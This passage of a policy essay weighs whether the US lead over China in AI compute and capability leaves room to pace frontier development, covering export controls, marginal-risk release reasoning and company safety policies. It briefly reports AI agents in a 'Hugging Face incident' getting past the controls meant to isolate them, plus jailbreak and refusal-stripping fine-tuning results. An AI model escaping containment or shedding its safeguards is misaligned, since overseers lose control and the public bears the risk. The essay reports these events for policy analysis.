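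*US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict* (Qi, 2026), an article in the state-run Global Times, quotes Chinese experts who think both American camps want to contain China. One of them, the telecoms analyst Ma Jihua, predicted that no company would slow down, because they "all want others to slow down while they keep running". The newspaper has an obvious interest in that reading, but Amodei and Johnson do both want the US to stay ahead, and Amodei told CBS that his "toughest dilemma" was what to do if China did not slow down too. They disagree about how soon AI could become dangerous and whether the present lead is big enough to allow a delay.

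### Would any lead be long enough?

One objection is that the argument would also rule out delay when the lead is wide. If every lost month helps China, then even a country with a five-year lead should not delay.

Some supporters of this view would oppose delay even with a wide lead. *America Is Winning the AI Race*, an essay in *The American Mind*, a conservative think tank's magazine, puts the US share of the world's compute at 75% and China's at 15%, and describes the race as "not particularly close". It still concludes that "the only safe margin is a widening one". Trump also gave the US lead as his reason not to slow down. This reasoning rules out delay whether China is close or the US has a wide lead to protect, so the conclusion would have been the same without DeepSeek's R1.

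A more careful supporter can avoid this. A two-month delay is much more likely to let China overtake when the lead is three months than when it is three years, so delay becomes less risky as the lead grows. According to the American Mind essay, China hides its progress and could surprise everyone, which would also be a reason to keep a large reserve. (The essay isn't reliable on every detail, and credits DeepSeek's paper in *Nature* to Nvidia.) Secrecy may justify treating a seven-month lag as if it were four, but not a rule that no lag is ever enough. None of the officials quoted here has said how long a lag would make some delay acceptable.

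### Selling chips to the rival

Critics also say some opponents of delay are inconsistent. If the US lead is so thin that American companies can't spend two months on testing, it seems strange to sell their Chinese rivals the chips those rivals are short of. In Paris, Vance promised to protect American AI and chip technology from theft and misuse, as The American Bazaar reported. Ten months later, in December 2025, Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200 chips to approved customers in China, with the US government taking 25% of the proceeds. The H200 has more memory and faster connections between chips than the H800s on which DeepSeek trained V3.

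Nvidia and Sacks have both replied that blocking the sales would lose customers to Huawei in the long run. But an argument against a two-month delay depends on the next few months being critical, and in those months extra chips help Chinese developers. Someone who thinks the long run matters more can defend the sales, but then has less reason to fear a short delay. Nvidia has a commercial interest in both positions, because it sells more chips if American companies build quickly and still more if Chinese companies are allowed to buy them.

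The charge counts against particular people but doesn't refute the argument. Lehane opposed state safety laws, and he also wanted to bar China from American AI systems and keep export controls in place. Those positions are consistent with each other, even if they are open to other objections.

### The time an accident would cost

The remaining objection is that even if only the race matters, haste could lose it. A serious accident might lead to a long halt, emergency laws or a collapse in investment, and any of these could cause a longer delay than the testing that would have prevented the accident. The Hugging Face attack did little damage, yet it helped prompt Sanders's call for a pause and the industry's call to slow down, and AI stocks fell in the days that followed. OpenAI also paused some of its training that autumn.

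The strength of this argument depends on the kind of delay. Suppose an accident would halt American frontier development for a year while China carried on. Delaying development by two months would save time on average only if it cut the chance of such an accident by more than two twelfths, or about 17 percentage points, which is a large reduction to achieve in two months. Delaying a release is much easier to justify. If research continues and the delay shortens the lead by only a week, a cut of two percentage points is enough.

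Opponents of delay can answer that a halt after an accident is a political choice, and that a government determined to beat China would not order one. In September 2026, the US government responded to the Hugging Face incident without ordering a halt, which supports their argument. A more destructive accident would put much more pressure on the government to order one. The calculation also counts only the lost months, not the people the accident harmed.

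## The view that the US lead in computing power leaves ample room

Some analysts think the US lead should be measured in computing power rather than in months, the unit used by most of the politicians and executives quoted so far. American models are only months ahead in capability, but the US has roughly five to ten times as much computing power as China. These analysts think American companies could use a good part of that computing power for safety without falling behind.

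### What a country can do with more chips

Lennart Heim, who studies AI chips, made this case in RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), just over three months after R1 came out. He compared compute to factory equipment. A company with one production line can still make a flagship product as good as anyone's, but it makes fewer of them at a higher cost and has little capacity left to try new designs. Similarly, China could put enough chips behind a few projects to build competitive models and still have far fewer for everything else. Heim expected Chinese models to match American ones during 2025, which was premature, but his argument doesn't depend on the date.

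DeepSeek's R1 was poor evidence of how much compute China had, because V3, the model it was built on, was trained on only 2,048 chips. Heim estimated that Huawei had used a front company to get enough silicon from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC to equal about a million of Nvidia's H100s. V3's training cluster, which used H800s that Nvidia derived from the H100, was about 0.2% of that size. China could have had a tenth as many chips as Heim estimated and still managed a run the size of V3's.

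CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank that works on defence, listed three things that depend on a country's total computing power: how advanced a model it can train, how widely it can deploy its models, and how many experiments its researchers can run to find better methods. Heim described deployed models as "virtual employees" and pointed out that a country with ten times the chips can employ ten times as many. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, quoted DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying that money had never been the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem".

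*Why America Wins*, by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the AI 2027 scenario, gives three reasons to doubt that China can make up for scarce chips with talented researchers. China graduates twice as many PhDs in science and engineering as the US, but research secrets leak quickly in both directions, the US recruits from the whole world, and researchers can't make much progress without chips to test their ideas on. In the group's model, a thousandfold increase in research talent with no extra compute sped up progress only 25 times. The group concluded that a Chinese talent advantage of two to four times "barely even registers" on that scale.

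That conclusion seems too strong. If the returns to talent are steady and a thousandfold increase in talent gives a 25-fold speed-up, then a fourfold increase gives a 1.9-fold speed-up. If the returns fall as researchers run short of chips, the first fourfold increase gives an even larger speed-up. The group's other two reasons better support the view that talent won't cancel out the US lead in compute.

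### Between five and ten to one

Nobody has a complete count of either country's AI chips. Estimates since 2024 differ in what they count, but all put the US far ahead. Three of the more recent ones come from Scott Alexander in *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* (2025), Parrack in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (2026), and the China analyst Dan Wang in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*.

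| Estimate | Date | What it measures | US to China |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project | 2024 | share of the world's advanced AI chips: 75% and 15% | 5 to 1 |
| RAND | May 2025 | share of total compute capacity: 77% and 12% | 6.4 to 1 |
| Alexander | November 2025 | total calculations per second | 10 to 1 |
| Parrack | October 2026 | AI compute | 9 to 1 |
| Freedom Frequency | November 2026 | compute capacity | 7 to 1 |

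Heim's text puts the US lead over China at "roughly 10 times", but the shares in his chart give a ratio of 6.4. Carnegie Endowment (2026) counted by location instead and found that almost three-quarters of the world's advanced AI clusters were in the United States as of May 2025. That is close to the AI Futures Project's figure for the US share, which also agreed with a survey of more than 500 AI supercomputers.

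The AI Futures Project predicted that the shares would stay about the same through 2027. So far this looks right, or slightly too low for the US. American companies are also spending far more on new capacity than Chinese ones. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* compares the $53 billion that Alibaba planned to invest in AI over three years with the $650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in a single year. On average, each of the four American companies planned to spend about nine times as much per year as Alibaba.

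### What safety rules would cost

Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, used the tenfold figure to work out how much safety laws could reduce the US lead. He started with the bills under discussion in 2025, such as California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. They mainly required large developers to publish a safety policy, protect whistleblowers, test whether their models could help cause mass casualties, and tell the government if they could.

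He put METR's yearly budget at $5 million and that of Apollo Research, a nonprofit that runs similar tests, at $15 million. He allowed $25 million for a large company to do the same work, and guessed that training GPT-6 would cost $25 billion to $75 billion. Testing would then add at most 0.1% to the cost. People at AI companies told him to assume ten times as much, or 1%, because most of the burden would come from complexity, staff and delay. He added perhaps another 1% for outside audits and a way to verify where chips are, which safety advocates were likely to ask for next.

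Suppose the US can train a model ten times as large as China's best, an advantage Alexander considered worth one to two years. If rules make training 2% more expensive, the same money buys a model about 9.8 times as large (10 ÷ 1.02). If every tenfold increase is worth the same amount of time, the US loses log(1.02) ÷ log(10), or about 0.9%, of that lead, which is three to six days. Alexander admitted that he might be wrong by a factor of ten, but even a 10% increase in training costs would shorten the lead by only 15 to 30 days.

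This is a good answer to Lehane's warning about state AI bills but a weaker one to someone who opposes pacing, because Alexander estimated the effect of paperwork and testing, not of a deliberate slowdown. By his conversion, slowing development by two months is equivalent to giving up a factor of 1.2 to 1.5 in compute, which would cut a tenfold advantage to between 6.8 and 8.3. That is a far larger loss than SB 53 would cause, though a country with a tenfold advantage could bear it.

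However, the US probably cannot train models ten times as large as China's. The tenfold ratio compares whole countries, and no American company owns all of America's chips. Parrack estimates that one leading US lab has about 3.5 times the computing power of a Chinese counterpart. By Alexander's conversion, that is a lead of 6.5 to 13 months. The low end is close to the seven-month average lag that Epoch AI measured, so the comparison between labs seems to explain the capability lag better than the national totals do. A two-month slowdown could therefore use up almost a third of the lead, a larger share than the national totals suggest.

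Alexander also thought safety rules might lengthen the lead. SB 53 requires companies to disclose how they protect unreleased models from theft, and a chip that reports its location is harder to smuggle.

### From chips to research speed

Avi Parrack wrote his analysis for Forethought, a research organisation, six weeks after Amodei's first pacing essay. He assumes that pacing would make AI safer and asks whether the US has enough of a lead to do it. One way to pace would be to cap the compute that labs use for research while they continue to deploy models. He concludes that the US seems to have enough of a lead, because its real advantage is "its multiyear lead on compute", not its research lead of a few months.

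Research speed doesn't increase in proportion to computing power. Some experiments can't start until others have finished, and researchers usually learn less from the hundredth parallel experiment than from the first. Parrack estimates that a lab with 3.5 times as much compute would do research about 1.9 times as fast as an equally capable rival. That is roughly the square root of 3.5, and if research speed follows this square-root rule, a lab needs four times as much compute to double its speed.

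The same rule makes chips cheap to give up. A lab that takes a quarter of its compute away from research keeps 87% of its speed, because the square root of 0.75 is 0.87. Starting from a 3.5-fold edge, an American lab has these options:

| Share of compute set aside | Compute left for research (Chinese lab = 1) | Research speed (Chinese lab = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| none | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| 10% | 3.2 | 1.8 |
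| 25% | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 43% | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| 71% | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Parrack suggests the US could set its research spending at, say, twice China's and use the rest for safety and security. This lab could then devote 43% of its compute to safety and security and still do research 1.4 times as fast as the Chinese lab. If it devoted 71%, the two labs would do research at the same speed.

Some proposals for pacing would use all of that lead. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026), by Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean of the AI Futures Project, gives the example of an American lab that spends 64% of its compute on making models more capable and only 4% on other research, such as safety. The lab cuts the 64% to 19% and gives most of the difference to customers. If a Chinese lab with 3.5 times less compute keeps spending 64%, the two labs then have almost the same amount of compute for making models more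 capable. Larsen and Dean also estimate that a stricter cap of 15% would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. Under that cap, the American lab would be slightly slower than the Chinese one.

The square-root rule doesn't fit the past very well. If an American lab worked 1.9 times as fast, a Chinese lab would make a little over six months of progress for each year of American progress, and the capability lag would grow by more than five months a year. Yet the lag has averaged only seven months since 2023. The American compute lead may have been smaller in earlier years. Chinese labs also get a lot of their progress from American work, through published research, distillation and possibly theft, so they can skip most of the experiments that failed.

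So an American lab's extra speed protects its lead less well than the table implies. But *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) points out that Chinese developers who learn from American models would also slow down if those models improved more slowly.

Parrack's second argument doesn't depend on research speed. Even if Chinese models were as good as American ones, the US could run about nine times as many copies of them. If China put half its compute into research, the US could match that amount and have about 17 times as much left for deployment (8.5 units against 0.5, taking China's total as 1 and the US total as 9). This calculation subtracts the matching amount only once, though several American labs would each want to match it. Even if five did, the ratio would be 13.

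Parrack imagines the extra copies as workers in the economy and, if necessary, as several AI defenders for every Chinese attacker. They help only if people put them to use. Alexander thinks China plans to accept models that are a year or two behind and deploy them faster in factories, drones and government, while better American models stay in data centres answering questions. A large lead in compute gives little protection against that, but racing faster to the next model wouldn't give much either.

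### If China pools its chips

One of the three objections Parrack lists to his own view is that China might pool its compute when the US can't. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* makes this point: "National compute totals are not what matter; concentrated capabilities are." It judges that China has enough chips to match training runs that use about 100,000 of them, and that it might keep up as American clusters grow to between 300,000 and 500,000 chips.

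The AI Futures Project estimated that Google, probably the American company with the most compute, had about 15% of the world's advanced AI chips, OpenAI 5 to 10%, and DeepSeek barely 1%. In its scenario, China starts to pool its chips in 2026 and gets 10% of the world's total into one national project, while the leading American project has 15 to 20%. The American advantage in compute is then 1.5 to 2 times instead of 3.5 times. By the square-root rule, American research would be 1.2 to 1.4 times as fast as China's, and the lab could set aside between a third and a half of its compute before losing its advantage in speed. That is much less than 71%, but still far more than any company is known to devote to safety.

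China doesn't seem to have pooled its computing power yet. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* describes private firms as still central to Chinese innovation, with the state supplying money, research support and subsidised compute. CSIS also expects a single frontier model to need millions of chips by 2030 if current trends continue, so pooling would help less over time. But this weakens Parrack's argument, because pooling would then be most effective in the next few years, when Amodei and the AI Futures Project both expect the critical period to fall.

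American companies use much of the national lead in compute to compete with each other. Several run similar experiments and train similar models, and each worries at least as much about the others as about DeepSeek. If one lab alone set aside 43% of its compute, it would stay ahead of its Chinese counterpart but fall behind its American competitors. The national lead therefore gives a single company very little room for delay, though it gives the industry as a whole room if a law or agreement binds every company at once. This is why Larsen and Dean want companies to disclose how they use their compute, and want independent auditors to check the figures.

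### Chips that reach China anyway

Parrack's next objection is that export controls might fail while the US is going slowly. Chinese production alone is unlikely to close the gap soon. CFR's *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make 800,000 AI chips in 2025, double the highest public estimate, and four million in 2027. Even then, the total computing power of Huawei's chips would fall from about 5% of Nvidia's to 2%. In testimony in June 2026, David Feith of the Hudson Institute, a conservative think tank, cited an IFP estimate that put Huawei's 2026 output at 1 to 2% of American production. Blablová and Rahman write in *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* that China's largest developers still rely mainly on Nvidia chips.

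The bigger risk is that China gets chips designed in the US. IFP's *Assessing the impacts of exporting the NVIDIA B30A AI chip* (2025) looked at a planned Nvidia chip with half the performance of the company's flagship at half the price. According to Alexander's summary of the results, the US would add 31 times as much compute as China in 2026 if no chips were smuggled, and 10 times as much if smuggling continued at its usual rate. If the US also sold China the B30A, it would add only about twice as much as China. In one scenario with very large exports, China would add more than the US.

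Those ratios are for new chips, and the existing stock changes more slowly. Suppose the US has 9 units of compute and China has 1, and the US adds another 9 over the next year. If the US adds ten times as much as China, the totals become 18 and 1.9, and the lead is still more than nine to one. If it adds only twice as much, the totals become 18 and 5.5, and the lead drops to 3.3 to one. One year of generous chip exports could therefore shrink the compute lead more than any safety rule Alexander considered.

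In December 2025, Trump partly loosened the limits on chip sales to China by agreeing to sell Nvidia's H200s, which belong to its Hopper generation. IFP had estimated that Chinese labs using Hopper chips could match American training supercomputers at about 50% extra cost. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, concluded that the H200 sales would help Chinese companies make up for their shortage of compute in the short term. How much the sales help depends on how many chips China buys.

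Smugglers bring more chips into China, often through Singapore and Malaysia. Both Alexander and the AI Futures Project complain that the US agency responsible for stopping them has too little money. But by Heim's account, the worst failure so far came when TSMC made about three million chip dies for Huawei because it didn't check who the customer was. By comparison, the highest estimates of smuggling in 2025 were in the tens of thousands of chips.

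Chinese companies can also legally rent advanced chips in data centres outside China. Counting chips by location therefore understates the computing power available to Chinese developers. Rented chips are less of a long-term threat than smuggled ones, because the US could cut off most large customers. A bill in Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, is meant to close the legal gap that allows these rentals.

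Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on December 2, 2026, describes US policy as at a crossroads between technology deals with China and strict enforcement of export controls, with something in between more likely than either. This uncertainty is a problem for any plan to pace development over a year or more, because a president can approve a large chip sale in a day, and a company that has already gone slowly for ten months can't recover that time. Anyone who favors pacing because of the US lead in compute therefore has a strong reason to ask for firm export controls first, as Amodei does.

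Like Amodei, the AI Futures Project expects even firm controls to work only for a limited time. It thinks China could make significant amounts of its own advanced chips in the early 2030s if enforcement stays mediocre, and in the late 2030s if the US and its allies tighten it.

### Losing the lead by accident

Parrack's last objection is that the US might slow down too much and find out too late that China had pulled ahead. Owning chips reduces this risk somewhat, because a lab that moves compute from research to customers or safety work can move it back. A company that had cancelled its data centres would not have that compute to use. In Larsen and Dean's example, raising the share of compute used for capabilities research from 19% to 64% would more than triple the amount available for it.

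The reserve helps only if the US notices a Chinese speedup in time. If Chinese AI had begun to improve itself quickly, a few months of extra speed might put it out of reach, even for a rival with more chips. The US would need good intelligence on Chinese research, or a larger margin if it can't get it. Running at 1.4 times the Chinese lab's speed leaves room for a mistake that only matching its speed would not.

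The US can also lose its lead through accidents caused by racing. Parrack points out that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release had set OpenAI back by weeks to months by the autumn of 2026, so a steadier pace might have been just as fast. He shares Aschenbrenner's worry about theft, and thinks a steadier pace would give companies time to improve their security. Even if a spy stole a model, China would not gain several million chips with it, so the US could still run many more copies than China could.

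## The view that open Chinese releases do not change what US companies should deploy

The arguments so far all depend on how far ahead the US is. Another view is that a US company doesn't need to know this to decide whether to release a finished model. A model is safe to release if it can't do serious harm or if its safeguards reliably prevent it. The company's staff test whether either is true, and the results don't change if a Chinese company publishes a weaker model in the meantime.

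Amodei came close to this view in his February 2025 interview with ChinaTalk. When Schneider asked about DeepSeek publishing R1's weights, Amodei called their availability "mostly — not entirely, but mostly — a red herring". He was talking mainly about business then, but in his next answer, which was about security, he said, "The most important thing is how powerful a model is." He didn't want a very powerful model to reach China through theft or release, and he wasn't concerned about a weak one either way. He did not say that American companies should ignore Chinese releases when they decide what to deploy, though that conclusion fits his reasoning.

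### The marginal-risk argument

The main objection is that a company should judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds, which depends heavily on what rivals have published. If anyone can already download a model that helps with cyberattacks, a US company that withholds a similar one loses sales and protects very few people, because attackers use the other model.

OpenAI reasoned this way in August 2025, when it released the open-weight model gpt-oss. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that OpenAI gave more weight than before to how much harm a model would add beyond existing technology, because a company can do little about an open-weight model once it is out. The paper compares gpt-oss with three Chinese open-weight models, R1-0528 (DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1), Moonshot's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3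 Thinking. On most of the biology tests, at least one of the three scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. A version of gpt-oss that OpenAI had trained to be as dangerous as possible scored about three to five points above R1-0528 on tests run with SecureBio, a biological-risk nonprofit. OpenAI had not given the Chinese models the same extra training, so the real difference was probably smaller.

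The researchers concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what people could already do in biology, and that conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. So open Chinese releases did affect what an American company deployed.

However, OpenAI had another reason to think the release was safe. Even the deliberately dangerous version did worse overall than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for serious danger. We therefore can't tell from this case whether OpenAI would release a model that was dangerous in itself but no more dangerous than the models people could already download.

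### Weaker, equal and stronger open models

Whether the marginal-risk argument works depends on how the open model compares with the US model under review. As an invented example, suppose the chance of a catastrophic cyberattack in a given year is 1% if attackers have no AI help and 6% if they can use the US model without effective safeguards.

| Best open model already available | Chance if the US model is held back | Chance if it is released | Added by the release |
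|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1% | 6% | 5 points |
| weaker than the US model | 2% | 6% | 4 points |
| equal to it | 6% | 6% | none |
| stronger than it | 9% | 9% | none |

The view that Chinese releases change nothing is nearly right if the open Chinese model is weaker than the American one. Releasing the American model still adds four of the original five percentage points of risk, and the total reaches 6% with or without the Chinese model. This is usually the case for the best American models, since Chinese models have trailed them by seven months on average.

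A weaker open model still matters in one respect, because an equally capable one may soon follow. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* describes a "defender's window", a brief period for defenders to find and fix weaknesses before the ability to attack them becomes widely available. If an equally capable open model is seven months away, a two-month release delay keeps the capability from most attackers for the full two months. If it is one month away, the second month of delay does much less to prevent misuse. Chinese releases therefore limit how long holding back a US model can help, even though they don't make that model any safer.

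Withholding a US model does little to prevent misuse if an open model is equally good at the dangerous skill, but overall scores can hide a difference in that skill. R1 matched o1 in competition mathematics but trailed it on doctoral-level science questions, which are probably a better guide to whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Even if the two models are equally capable, a well-designed commercial product may reach amateurs who could not set up a downloaded model.

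If the open Chinese model is stronger, there is even less reason to withhold the US one. This could easily happen with a small or cheap American model, or with an open-weight one like gpt-oss that is weaker than its developer's best. It would be unusual for a frontier model, so the marginal-risk argument is weakest for the models that people worry about most.

### What the comparison leaves out

The table covers only misuse, where an attacker can substitute one model for another, and doesn't apply to a model that does harm on its own initiative. The AI agents in the Hugging Face incident were OpenAI's own, and they got past the controls meant to isolate them during internal tests. An equally capable Chinese model on the internet would not have made that less dangerous. Accident risks add up. If two companies each run a model with a 2% chance of causing a disaster in a year, and the risks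 are independent, the chance of at least one disaster is almost 4%. A company therefore has no reason to worry less about losing control of its own model because a rival has released one.

Small additions can also build up over many releases. If ten developers each add half a percentage point to the risk of an attack, the total rises by five points, though each can truthfully say that its own release added little. After August 2025, the next developer could include gpt-oss among the models it compared its own release with. The comparison can change during a single review, as Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking both came out after OpenAI and SecureBio had completed their analysis.

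A company could deal with this by measuring risk against a fixed date, as OpenAI and Anthropic both do in part. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), its policy on severe risks, rates a model "High" in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools available in 2021. Anthropic uses the best AI models of 2023 as its baseline when assessing whether a model could replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. A Chinese release in 2026 can't change either baseline, so it can't make an American model count as less dangerous in these assessments, but it can still affect what the company decides to do about the danger.

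### Safeguards in Chinese and American models

Most of the evidence on safeguards comes from tests of how often a model refuses harmful requests. In the best-known test, by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak (a trick for getting around safeguards), compared with 8% for American models.

Anthropic's own tests found a smaller difference. *Questions for the Record* (Clark, 2025), written answers to a House committee by the company's head of policy, reports tests of several models on 24 expert-level questions about biological weapons, all of which specialists had rated as concerning. R1-0528 refused four, while two Claude 4 models refused 13 and 12, about half the questions and three times as many as R1-0528. These figures don't support a committee member's statement to Clark that models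 like Claude "consistently refuse" such requests. The two sets of tests aren't directly comparable, since an expert question can be worrying without being openly malicious, and a model may have good reason to answer some of them.

The difference appears to have continued into 2026. According to Anthropic, an independent assessment published in April of that year found that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 failed to refuse requests related to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons far more often than American frontier models did. Anthropic also says that, as of 2025, none of the 13 leading Chinese developers had disclosed any tests for such dangers. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this comparison, but CAISI does not, and its results also favor American models.

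Refusal rates are less informative about an open-weight model than about one that people can use only through its developer. Wallace and colleagues briefly trained gpt-oss further, which cut its refusals of unsafe requests to close to zero with little loss of ability. Anyone with the right skills and equipment can do something similar to any open-weight model, including American ones. Reliable refusals still stop casual users, but they are a weak barrier to a determined group.

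These results suggest that an American company shouldn't take DeepSeek's or Moonshot's standards as a guide to its own. But they also strengthen the opposing marginal-risk argument, because an open model that rarely refuses is more useful to an attacker than one that often does.

In 2025, though, the available models were not yet very dangerous. Clark wrote that the R1 models often complied with harmful requests but lacked the capabilities to "create materially new national security risks". A US company with a model that did have those capabilities could not have justified deploying it by arguing that R1 had already created the same risks.

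### What company policies allow

OpenAI wrote the marginal-risk argument into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, three months after R1 came out. The clause applies if another developer releases a system that reaches the High or "Critical" level of danger without comparable safeguards. High means that a model significantly increases existing risks of severe harm, such as the death of thousands of people, and Critical means that it creates risks of a new kind. OpenAI may then require less of its own safeguards in the same area, but only if it:

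- has rigorously confirmed that the other release happened and meets this description,
- judges that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm,
- publicly acknowledges the change, and
- keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to back this up.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to one line, in which OpenAI says it "may adjust our requirements" after such a release. The line is from OpenAI's announcement of the new policy, *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), and the next sentence lists the conditions.

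The condition that OpenAI remain more protective than its rival would hardly restrain it if the rival were DeepSeek, whose model complies with nearly every jailbroken request. The important condition is that overall risk must not meaningfully rise, and OpenAI judges that itself. If it judges honestly, the clause leads to the right decision in all three cases in the table, because a weaker open model would not justify relaxing anything, while an equal or stronger one might. But the clause doesn't distinguish misuse from accidents. It covers AI self-improvement as well as weapons and cyberattacks, and a rival's recklessness with self-improvement gives OpenAI no good reason to be less careful with it.

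R1 almost certainly could not have triggered the clause. In the same document, OpenAI said that even its most advanced models, without safeguards, were not yet capable enough to pose severe risks in areas like biology and cybersecurity. The clause also does not permit relaxing safeguards merely because a rival is close behind or winning customers.

The April 2025 framework was still in use in 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published that May to show how the company meets new laws, describes it as the foundation of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks. In August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks and that its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI's main reasons were the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that its upcoming model Astra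 might reach the Critical level for cyberattacks. Two weeks later, *Path to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached that level and needed stronger safeguards. The slowdown and the stronger safeguards both followed from what OpenAI's own models could do, as the view in this section recommends. By late September, OpenAI was working on a further framework for the safety of training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*.

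Anthropic changed its policy more fundamentally. It had committed to pause development and deployment if it could not put the required protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains. It dropped this promise in February 2026. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on July 8, separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry-wide recommendations on its own, but it has promised to try to follow them where it can be confident that other relevant developers are doing the same.

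Anthropic argues that if one developer stopped to work on safety while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the one that stopped would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic said that this situation had not yet arisen but was likely enough to prepare for. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

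This is closer to the argument that a narrow lead leaves no room for delay than to the marginal-risk argument. Anthropic is worried about losing its place among the leading developers, which could happen even if no rival published a model's weights. The rivals it is worried about need not be Chinese either.

Mowshowitz criticized the change in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, writing that Anthropic was "basically giving up on hard commitments and barriers to releasing models", though he appreciated its honesty about this. The person who led the rewrite replied to such concerns in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post says that earlier versions had always warned that Anthropic might revise key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones, but that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself.

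Anthropic kept some protections that don't depend on rivals. If a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, the company says it will maintain or improve its current safeguards, which include separate programs that screen for dangerous requests. That plan would still apply if a Chinese open-weight model had no such screening. The stricter measures, such as security good enough to stop well-resourced attackers from stealing a model, depend on what others do.

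### Customers and release dates

A company can accept that a Chinese release doesn't make its own model safer and still feel pressure to release sooner. Suppose a two-month delay for safety tests would cost it $100 million in sales if it had no close rival, and $300 million if customers could switch to a cheap Chinese model. The danger from an early release is the same in both cases, but the company has three times as much to gain by skipping the tests when it has a close rival. This prediction about what companies will do doesn't refute a view about what they should do, but it does mean that companies are less likely to follow that view when the lead is narrow.

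Amodei has called openness a red herring, but his argument leaves this pressure in place. He told ChinaTalk that a model's strength accounts for 80 to 90% of how much it matters as a competitor, and that he had seen no evidence of customers preferring a model because its weights were open. Someone also has to pay for the chips that run a freely downloaded model. If Amodei is right, a strong Chinese model takes customers from American companies whether its weights are open or closed.

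The strength of the pressure depends on how many customers would switch. In May 2026, Anthropic said that businesses were adopting Chinese open-weight models more slowly than closed frontier models, and that Chinese developers seemed to be keeping their best models to themselves. Two months later, Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3, so not all of them were doing so. Even a law binding every American company would not entirely remove the pressure, because some customers might still switch to a Chinese model while they waited.

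## The view that racing defeats the purpose of a lead

Some scholars think the main danger is the competition between American and Chinese companies, which would continue under a law that binds only the American ones. They think a narrow lead gives both countries a reason to slow down together, while opponents of delay treat it as a reason to hurry.

### The footrace

The philosopher Simon Goldstein and the law professor Peter Salib made this case in *DeepSeek Points Toward U.S.-China Cooperation, Not a Race* (2025), published on the national security website Lawfare six weeks after R1 came out. They doubted that DeepSeek had caught up, since OpenAI had already announced o3, a stronger model than o1. But they wrote that if the two countries were level, both should race less.

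They ask readers to imagine a ten-mile footrace in which the winner gets $50 million and the loser dies. A runner who starts half a mile from the finish, with the opponent still at the beginning, might reasonably run. If both runners start at the beginning, each has about an even chance of dying, and they would do better to call off the race. In the AI version, the winner dominates the world economically and militarily, perhaps permanently, and the loser is at its mercy.

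Goldstein and Salib don't put numbers on this, but some invented ones make the reasoning easier to follow. Suppose dominating the world is worth 100 to either country, being at the other's mercy costs 300, and calling off the race leaves both at 0. If both race from a level start, each can expect half of 100 minus half of 300, or −100. If only one races, it wins. The US result comes first in each cell:

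| | China stops | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US stops | 0, 0 | −300, 100 |
| US races | 100, −300 | −100, −100 |

As Goldstein and Salib argue, both countries prefer stopping together to racing each other. But they face a prisoner's dilemma, because each does better by racing whatever the other does. If China stops, the US gets 100 by racing and 0 by stopping. If China races, the US loses 100 by racing and 300 by stopping. Neither government can simply look to see whether the other has stopped, so they need some other way to check.

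The size of the lead also matters. If the US had a 90% chance of winning, its expected payoff from racing would be 0.9 × 100 − 0.1 × 300 = 60, so it would rather race than call the race off. With these payoffs, the US would break even at a 75% chance of winning. This argument against racing is therefore strong when the countries are close and gets weaker as the US pulls ahead. Goldstein and Salib accept this, since they think the runner with the huge head start may be right to run.

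They also consider whether rewards might grow faster than the lead itself. In their example, an AI that is 5% better than the rival's brings a 5% gain in income or military prospects, and one that is 10% better brings 20%, so the second step adds three times as much as the first. They conclude that level rivals have the least to gain from the next step, especially since the other side can match it. This argument is less convincing, because if a small lead makes the next, more valuable step easier, level rivals have a strong reason to fight for the small lead. Rewards that grow faster than the lead would also be a problem for Amodei, because they imply that a country would lose more from a month of delay the further ahead it was.

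Instead of a race, Goldstein and Salib propose a joint laboratory with two chief executives, one American and one Chinese, and equal control for both governments. Both countries would get the most powerful models at the same time, so neither would have a period of superiority that it could exploit or the other would fear. But the plan works only if the joint laboratory stays ahead of every other laboratory, and Goldstein and Salib don't explain how to get OpenAI or Anthropic to fall behind it.

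### The Manhattan Trap

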